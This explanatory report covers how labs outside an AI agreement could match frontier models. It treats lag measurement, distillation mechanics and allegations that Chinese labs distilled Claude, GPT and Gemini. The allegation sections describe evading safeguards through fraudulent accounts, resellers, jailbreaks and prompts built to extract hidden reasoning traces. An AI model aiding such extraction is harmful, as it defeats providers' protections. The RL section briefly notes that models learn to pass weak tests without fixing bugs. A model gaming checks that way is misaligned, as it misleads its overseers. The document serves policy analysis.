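# How AI labs outside an international agreement could keep up with the frontier: distillation, published research, talent and espionage

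## What it means to follow the frontier from outside an agreement

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI models at a given time. In late 2026 a handful of American companies make them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A group of Chinese developers that includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai is some months behind. An international agreement on frontier AI would commit its member countries to common rules for these models. No such agreement is in force, but its rules might limit the computing power used in a single training run, require tests for dangerous abilities before release, and oblige developers to secure their models against theft.

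If an international agreement to limit AI development came into force, some countries would probably stay out, and an AI developer in such a country (an outside lab) could go on building what the members had agreed not to build. How much that matters depends on how far behind the lab is. A lab five years behind could do little to undermine the agreement, but one five months behind could soon offer anyone the abilities that the members were holding back, and members who saw it catching up would be tempted to drop their own limits. The members' own work also helps the lab catch up. Since no such agreement exists yet, most of the evidence on how well outside labs could keep up comes from Chinese labs' efforts to match American models.

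### How a model is made

A language model consists mainly of its weights, an enormous set of numbers that a computer uses to work out what text should come next. Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next word in trillions of words of text, much of it from the internet, and after every batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct words more likely. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of language, fact and computer code, but it is a poor assistant because it only continues text.

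Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) repeats the procedure on a far smaller and better collection of text, example answers of the kind the developer wants. A person or another model can write these answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a problem, a program or a second model scores them, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to good scores. RL can therefore find solutions that were not in any example. It works best where a machine can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, were the first so-called reasoning models, which learn through RL to write out a long chain of steps (a reasoning trace) before they answer.

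All of this takes compute, meaning chips and the time to run them. It also takes data, methods (the design of the model and the recipe for training it) and people who know how to make the recipe work. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that most of the compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments rather than finished models. A lab that already knows which experiments succeed can avoid some of that spending, and this is a large part of what a follower stands to gain.

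An outside lab can draw on the members' work through four channels. Distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), supplies ready-made answers and sometimes the reasoning behind them as training data. Published research supplies methods, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, let the lab build on pre-training that someone else has done. Researchers who change employer bring tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how. Theft can supply almost anything, from training code to the weights of a finished frontier model. None of these channels supplies chips, but each can help a lab do more with the chips it has, which matters because Chinese labs have much less compute than American ones.

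### Matching the released frontier, matching the internal one, passing both

For an outside lab, "keeping up" can mean any of three goals. The most modest is to match the released frontier, meaning the best models that outsiders can use. The lab can query these models and see what it has to match. Unless it steals the weights, though, it will still face a delay because it has to do its own training run. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for this run, while the rival moved on.

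Matching the internal frontier is harder, because developers test and use models before releasing them and hold some back altogether. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous newsletter author scaling01 (2026), gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff could use it from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April, though it is uncertain whether the February version was quite the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro brought the released frontier to about the same level on 23 April. In this case, the internal frontier was about two months ahead of any model outsiders could query, in addition to any lag shown by public scores. An outside lab cannot distill a model it cannot query, but hiring the developer's staff or stealing from the developer could still help.

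Epoch AI distinguishes three ways for a lab with little compute to get more out of it: invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' models. Only the first gives the lab a chance of passing both frontiers. The other two only help it catch up, though once it has caught up, it needs a smaller discovery of its own to get ahead.

Which goal matters depends on whether the agreement lets its members keep advancing. If they advance under supervision, the outside lab has to keep making progress just to avoid falling further behind. If they stop, a lab five months behind would catch up and then pass them simply by continuing its own work, whether or not it used distillation, published research, recruitment or espionage.

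### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and an outside lab matching it. Measuring it requires a scale that can compare models from different years. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) does not stay useful for long enough, because every 2026 model scores near 100% on a test that separates 2023 models.

The most widely used answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The idea comes from school examinations, where statisticians compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula. For a model of capability C and a benchmark of difficulty D and slope α,

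expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how sharply the score rises around that point. Two benchmarks in Epoch's example both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only the scores. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between values on the scale are meaningful. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

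Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 yield these gaps between the best American and the best Chinese model on six dates:

| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2023 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Baichuan2-13B, 102.6 | 24 |
| 7 May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.6 | DeepSeek-V2, 124.6 | 3 |
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 146.1 | 7 |
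| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 11 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5 |

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, gives slightly different figures for the gap. It puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025, with Fable 5 later at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. SCSP read its historical values off an Epoch chart by eye, and Epoch refits every score as new results come in, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. The 2023 figure is even less certain, because on Epoch's present scores the gap fell from 24 points to 14 within that September, as two stronger Chinese models came out. The general pattern still holds. The gap was very large in 2023, had mostly closed by mid-2024 and has since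 moved between about 3 points and 14. It reached 14 only briefly, when o1 was released in December 2024. Nine days later DeepSeek-V3 appeared and the gap shrank to about 10.

A one-point gap represents less time than it used to. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since, so a point has gone from about two months of progress to less than one. To measure the lag in months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on each day and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. The gap is 3 points in both the second and third rows of the table, but DeepSeek-R1 had overtaken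 American models that were only four months old.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, nearly all the best of which are Chinese, lagged by an average of four months and 8 points in the first five months of 2026. Its test was more lenient than the one that gave seven months, because it counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings. A stricter rule would have given six months. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, scored above GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and below GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March). It was therefore between four and a half and five and a half months behind on the day it appeared. By 1 September no Chinese model had beaten it, and the same calculation gave a lag of nearly seven months. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release, so a figure taken just after a Chinese launch makes the gap look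 smaller than it usually is.

American labs have advanced a good deal since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, compared with about 168 on the earlier trend. That is 17 points above Kimi K3, but the two models are four months apart, and the comparison leaves out anything Chinese labs released in between.

All these lags look backward. For an agreement, the forward lag is often more useful, meaning the time an outside lab will need to reach what members have today. scaling01 extrapolated the Chinese trend and found that it would reach the estimated level of Mythos Preview, 161 points, in March 2027, 11 months after the model's announcement. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave a little under nine months. The estimate assumes linear trends and uses a preliminary score for Kimi K3 that was nearly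 two points too low, so it is probably somewhat too long. It is still much longer than the backward lag of about five months that scaling01 calculated.

### Why the scores may mislead

Other measures show hardly any gap. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found China had nearly caught up with the United States, based on ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic's top model led by 2.7% in March 2026, and the Index called the gap "effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) drew the same conclusion from Kimi K3 ranking first on Arena for front-end coding (building web pages).

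Kimi K3's coding rating was 1,679 and Fable 5's 1,631. The 3% difference means little in itself, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. On the usual Elo scale, those ratings mean voters would prefer Kimi K3's page about 57 times in 100. That is a real achievement in coding, but Kimi K3 is well behind in mathematics. The news site The Decoder reports that it got about 39% right on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. Cybersecurity, which would presumably matter to an agreement, lies in between. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put October's best open-weight model six to seven months behind.

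The ECI averages over such differences, and there are reasons to think it understates the gap. Epoch AI notes that most models the leading companies have not released have no score, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), likewise thinks that Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use. scaling01 adds that two models may have equal scores while one needs far more computation per answer, and a country that can run fewer copies of its model gets less out of it. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work, for either side. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two top models on tasks from Epoch's own office, and neither met the standard for an employee.

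A narrowing gap also doesn't show what is causing it. The index uses only test scores, so it can't distinguish a new method from a copied one. SCSP, whose report argues that Chinese firms have extracted American capabilities on an industrial scale, acknowledges that convergence "does not establish causation" and that Chinese engineers have made real gains of their own. Distillation is one possible cause among several. Another is that catching up is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which direction works. The popular tests are also public and well suited to RL. Size matters too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and Mowshowitz notes that K3's provisional score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

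Sometimes the gap narrows because the leader's released models barely improve. Between 23 April and 16 July 2026, it shrank from 11 points to 5, while the released American frontier rose by less than one point. scaling01 suspected at the time that American companies were holding back stronger models because the law on releasing them was unsettled. If so, part of the apparent catch-up came from a pause in releases, and the outside labs had gained less on the internal frontier than the table suggests. Measuring how much distillation contributed requires other evidence, such as providers' access logs and experiments that train the same student model with and without a teacher's answers.

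## How one model is trained on another's answers

Distillation began as a way for companies to make their own models cheaper to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), written at Google, named the method and built on earlier experiments by Rich Caruana. Averaging the predictions of many networks gives better results than using one, but running all of them for every user costs too much, so the researchers wanted one small network that behaved like the whole group. An outside lab would apply the same idea to another company's model, with far less access than the Google researchers had to their own networks.

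### Matching the whole distribution

Some of their networks classified images of handwritten digits. For each class i (the digits 0 to 9), such a network computes a score z_i, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

The sum runs over all the classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which is normally set to 1. Raising it flattens the distribution and gives unlikely classes a larger share of the probability.

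Ordinary training uses only the correct label, such as "2" for an image of a handwritten 2. A trained teacher also assigns a probability to every wrong answer. In an example from Hinton and his co-authors, the teacher gives one handwritten 2 a one in a million chance of being a 3 and a one in a billion chance of being a 7, and reverses these figures for another 2. The ratio between the probabilities shows which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. Numbers this small barely affect training, so the researchers raise the temperature of both the teacher and the student, which makes the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 20, which they used in one experiment, the first image would be about half as likely to be a 3 as a 2, and a little over a third as likely to be a 7.

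Training lowers a number called the loss, which here has two parts:

L = (1 − λ) · T² · H(p, q) + λ · H(y, q′)

In this formula, p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at temperature T. The correct label is y, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and q′ is the student's distribution at temperature 1. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i log q_i, which for a given p is lowest when q equals p. The weight λ sets how much the correct labels count, and the researchers got their best results by keeping it low. The factor T² compensates for higher temperatures, which shrink the effect of the teacher's probabilities on the student by a factor of about T².

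On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network (the student) made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after training to match the probabilities that a larger network (the teacher) gave to each digit. The teacher made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. Once they had corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

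### What an API leaves out

A language model makes a similar classification at each position in a text. The classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary, and the model gives each one a probability of coming next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, describes how Kim and Rush adapted distillation to text in 2016. In one version, the developer computes the cross-entropy between teacher and student at every position and adds up the results.

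This requires the teacher's full list of probabilities. Most customers reach a frontier model through an API, the interface that carries requests to a model on the provider's computers, and what comes back is text. At each position the provider's software draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and the customer receives only that token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter, therefore says that the technical form of distillation is impossible through an API. A lab can still treat the teacher's text as the correct answer and minimise its negative log-likelihood:

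L = −Σ_t log q(u_t | s, u_<t)

Here s is the prompt, u_t is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, u_<t is the part of the answer before that token, and q is the probability the student assigns to u_t. This is the ordinary SFT loss, applied to examples written by a model.

A small example shows what the lab loses. Suppose the text so far is "The bridge closed because of the", and only three tokens can follow. The student has learned nothing yet and gives each of them a third. One training step moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own:

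| Next token | Teacher | Student | Change, whole distribution | Change, sample is "wind" | Change, sample is "flood" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wind | 0.60 | 0.33 | +0.27 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| flood | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.33 | +0.67 |
| fire | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.23 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

If the lab has the teacher's whole distribution, the training step raises the student's probability for "wind", lowers it for "fire" and barely changes it for "flood". Further steps bring the probabilities to 0.60 for "wind", 0.30 for "flood" and 0.10 for "fire", where they stop changing. If the lab has only the sample "wind", the step lowers "flood" and "fire" equally, although the teacher gives "flood" three times the probability of "fire". Repeating that step would push the student's probability for "wind" towards 1, when the teacher's was only 0.60. Three times in ten the sample will be "flood", and the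 step will then lower "wind", even though the teacher gives it the highest probability.

Averaged over the possible samples, weighted by how often each occurs, the changes are exactly those for the whole distribution. For "wind" that is 0.6 × 0.67 − 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.27. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, explains that in general sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so training on it has the same objective. Training this way takes many more samples, however. A hundred draws at this one position would estimate the 0.60 to within about five percentage points, and a token with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a million draws. In a long answer hardly any passage occurs twice, so the lab rarely gets a second draw and has to rely on the student generalising from similar passages. A student should therefore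 learn what the teacher usually does much sooner than its rarer alternatives.

### From prompts to a finished student

According to Interconnects, what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written. The work begins with collecting prompts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that a good collection for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has around a million prompts and that finding them is often the hardest part. A model can help by writing new prompts from a few examples or varying old ones. The prompts determine which of the teacher model's abilities the student model will see. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a lab moves into a field where its model is weak, and he gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead.

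The lab then collects the teacher's answers. Alpaca, a collection that Stanford researchers released in 2023, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has more than a million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Its answers are about fifty times as long on average because they include long reasoning.

The lab then filters the answers, removing duplicates and poor ones. Where a program can check the result, the lab can request several answers to the same prompt and keep only the correct ones (rejection sampling). Filtering also guards against model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-written text lose rare facts and variety. Lambert's textbook says the danger comes mostly from unfiltered, repetitive text from a single model, and that good filters, several teacher models and some human writing largely prevent it.

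The lab then fine-tunes the student on what remains. It may also mix some of the material into mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. The result depends on more than the teacher's ability. Thinking Machines warns that a student can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy, and Interconnects reports many cases in which a teacher's text unexpectedly made the student worse. Two open research projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers. According to the natolambert post, a smaller model often works better, so a lab that loses access to the strongest model may still have access to the teacher that works best.

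After fine-tuning, the lab gathers more data, filters again and runs extensive RL. Lambert says fine-tuning is only the start of a long process, and that its share of the final performance has fallen as labs have expanded RL.

### Answers, reasoning, grades and tasks

A strong model can supply four kinds of material for training another model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of training on Claude without permission and describes requests for all four kinds.

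The simplest kind of output to train on is a finished answer, such as an essay or a working program, which goes straight into the dataset for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reasoning traces go into the same dataset.

A strong model can also grade the student's attempts. The lab sends it an attempt and a rubric (a list of criteria), then uses the score as the reward in RL. This makes RL possible where no program can check the answer. Lambert's textbook gives an example rubric for grading responses to a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some criteria are strict, such as listing exactly five objects from different cultures and periods, and others are matters of judgement, such as whether the text conveys intrigue. A judgement from a person costs a dollar or more, and one from a model costs less than a cent. But model graders tend to rate their own writing more highly,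 and such a bias skews the whole dataset in the same direction, while people's errors vary.

Even at that price, an RL run may need grades for a huge number of attempts. Lambert argues that labs cannot afford to use a model like Anthropic's Fable this way and would not gain much from it. He thinks the grading requests Anthropic observed were too few to have had a substantial effect, and that they probably served a small experiment or helped the developer start on its own grading model.

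The fourth use is to have the strong model write tasks for RL. Anthropic mentions tens of thousands of unique tasks. A lab that has a task and a way to check solutions can reuse both to train its next student, even after losing access to the model that wrote the task.

### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

If the lab has only the answer to "What is 17 × 24?", the student learns to produce 408 at once, which doesn't help it with 18 × 26. A trace might read "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and together they make 408." Each step is easy to predict from the ones before it, and the procedure works for other numbers. The trace for a hard problem may be thousands of tokens long and include false starts, checks and corrections. The teacher acquired these habits through its own RL, which took a great many failed attempts. A lab with the trace gets an example of the habits without having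 to repeat those attempts.

Traces also give the student's own RL a better start. RL strengthens successful attempts, so the student has to produce some. If it solves a type of problem only once in 10,000 attempts, the lab will use nearly all its computing on attempts that teach the student nothing. Fine-tuning on traces might raise the rate to one in ten, so that almost every batch contains a success. Starting with traces saves compute but isn't essential. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model in January 2025 by applying RL directly to a pre-trained model, with no example traces, although the resulting text was hard to read.

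Most providers now hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the reasoning can contain information withheld from the final answer and can help others reproduce the model's abilities. There is some evidence that summaries are less useful for training another model. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that student models scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, after training on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8, and 71.8% after training on summarised ones. OpenAI also found that exact traces worked better than high-level summaries for coding and defensive security work, even after supervised fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.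 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran these tests on their own models while defending a decision to hide the traces. It is unsurprising that full traces worked better, but 71.8% is still a high score, so summaries are evidently still useful for training.

### Why reinforcement learning cannot be copied from outputs

In a typical RL step, the student makes several attempts at one task and a program scores them. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. The algorithm weights each attempt by its score minus the average, making the tokens in passing attempts more likely (+0.75) and those in failing attempts less likely (−0.25). The student therefore learns from the difference between its own better and worse attempts. A teacher's solution may be better than all eight, but training on it is just more SFT, because it contains no information about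 where this particular student goes wrong. The student also has to make new attempts after each update, because the update changes the student and the old attempts go out of date.

Practice on its own attempts matters for a student model because small errors accumulate. A student trained only on a teacher's text has always continued from a well-written beginning, but in use it has to continue from its own writing. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of departing from what the teacher would write, the student has a 37% chance of writing a thousand tokens without departing and less than a 1% chance of writing five thousand.

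Lambert's textbook borrows a result from imitation learning research on how a student's errors compound. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and L the number of steps. An error at step t can spoil the L − t steps that follow, and summing over every t gives a worst-case loss that grows with εL², so doubling the length can quadruple the loss. When the student trains on its own attempts and gets corrections on them, it can learn to recover, and the loss may grow only with εL. Lambert treats the formula as an analogy for language models because its assumptions don't hold exactly for them.

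An outside lab must therefore generate the attempts on its own chips, and Interconnects notes that generation accounts for most of the compute in RL. The lab also needs practice environments. A programming environment might include a copy of a software project, a description of a bug and tests that pass only when the student has fixed it. The tests have to be hard to cheat, or the student will learn to pass them without fixing the bug. A teacher can draft these tasks, but the lab still has to run them reliably and at scale.

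The American company Cognition shows how much depends on this work. It builds coding models by running further RL on open-weight models that Moonshot had already trained extensively with RL. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, started from Kimi K2.7 and report 42.3% on Cognition's own FrontierCode benchmark, compared with 30.1% for Moonshot's coding version of the same model. They credit better infrastructure, more stable training, better data and new techniques for long tasks. They also had to manage entropy collapse, in which the model's attempts become so alike that comparing them teaches it little. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) applies further RL to the much larger Kimi K3 and reports gains of five to six points on many benchmarks. On the difficult Terminal-Bench 4, however, SWE-2 still trailed Claude Fable 5.1, scoring 27.3% compared with 55.8%.

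### On-policy distillation

Ordinary RL gives one score for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. On-policy distillation also trains the student on text it wrote itself, which is what "on-policy" means, but a teacher model scores every token. Thinking Machines compares the methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. Training on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like playing one's own games with a coach who rates every move.

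The score for a token is the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives it minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives it:

A_t = log p(a_t | s, a_<t) − log q(a_t | s, a_<t)

Here a_t is the token the student wrote at position t. In the bridge example, a student that writes "wind" gets a score of ln 0.60 − ln 0.33, or about +0.59. The score is −0.11 for "flood" and −1.20 for "fire". The algorithm makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

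Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases that led the student into this mistake, but not the wrong number at the end, which was predictable from the preceding text.

The method can take very little compute. Alibaba's Qwen team, whose figures Thinking Machines reproduces, compared two ways of improving a small model that scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

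A lab can't do on-policy distillation with answers bought through an API. It has to submit text that its own student model wrote and get back the teacher's probability for every token. An API that returns only newly written text doesn't provide those probabilities. The two models often also need to share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, so that the probabilities line up. A lab that has the teacher's weights can easily compute the probabilities itself. Labs can therefore use their own models or open-weight ones as teachers, and they could use a closed frontier model if someone stole the weights.

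Developers often use their own models as teachers. Xiaomi and DeepSeek have both trained separate specialists, for example in mathematics and in code, and then used on-policy distillation from all of them to produce one general model. Anthropic says that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The student model sometimes outperforms its teacher. Lambert recalls a period, probably around Claude 3.5, when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. He concludes that a Chinese model trained partly on the outputs of American models could in principle surpass the best American models, though he thinks this is unlikely.

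## The allegations that Chinese labs distilled American models

American companies and the US government have accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. They say the labs used false accounts and resellers to collect answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, then trained their own models on those answers. The accusers have published fairly detailed evidence that some of these labs queried American models on a large scale, but much less evidence of which Chinese models were trained on the answers, and almost none of how much the training improved those models.

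### The companies' accusations

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Later that month, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but gave no details. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had seen people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in late 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published the number of requests.

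OpenAI repeated the charge in February 2026 in a letter to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China. According to Chiacu's report for Reuters, OpenAI warned that DeepSeek was targeting it and other leading American companies to replicate their models and use them in its own training. In a threat report published the same month, Google described one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, but it did not name a Chinese lab. Toner (2026) cites both documents in her Senate testimony and says American companies have had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse, partly because stricter checks would also make the products harder for ordinary customers to use.

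Anthropic gave much fuller figures on 23 February 2026, when it named three labs and reported over 16 million exchanges (each a request and Claude's reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million further exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. SCSP says that activity took place between 22 April and 5 June.

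| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, safe versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in multi-step tasks |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning in multi-step tasks, software engineering, long tasks |

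DeepSeek is the best known of the four, but it accounts for less than 1% of the February total, while MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths. The Alibaba campaign was larger than the other three combined and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day.

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of common infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The DeepSeek accounts synchronized their traffic and shared payment methods, and request metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at the lab. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's public product plans. It discovered that campaign while MiniMax was still preparing a model. When Anthropic released a new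 Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used resellers. These businesses run large networks of accounts, replace any that Anthropic bans and mix the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Some of the requests make little sense except as a way to produce training data. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which yields a substitute for a hidden reasoning trace. It also asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these alternatives to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

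### The US government's accusations

On 23 April 2026, the heads of federal agencies received a memo on the issue from Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) to extract capabilities. The State Department sent a cable telling American diplomats around the world to raise the matter with other governments. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese account critical of the crackdown, reports that the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

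On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale, and that the platform switched between several means of access to avoid detection, as Baptista reported for Reuters.

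The fullest official accusation came on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. It covers all six labs.

| Lab | Period | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Used 12 Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train V3 and R1 |
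| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Used 18 models, among them GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve software engineering, customer service dialogue and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve the coding and agent functions of Step 4 |
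| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | Collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies the Claude model in the last row as Opus 4.8 and its step-by-step reasoning as the target. Anthropic also covered Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, in a threat report that September.

The agencies conclude that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it, and that the Chinese government likely knew about it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the second claim is carefully worded, since the agencies say "likely" and do not allege that the government directed the distillation.

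### What Chinese documents show

Chinese researchers have described some of their distillation openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the training material.

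In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with GPT-4o mini, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

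Alibaba researchers published a more systematic method in April 2025. For languages other than Chinese, they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write the training examples, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to do the planning. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach is attractive to a team short of compute because it can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it repeatedly.

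Reuters earlier reviewed papers collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. The review, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that people linked to the People's Liberation Army also widely used the outputs of powerful models to train small, specialised ones that they could run locally. Cheung goes further in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, interpreting the published literature as evidence of a premeditated effort to acquire American models' step-by-step reasoning.

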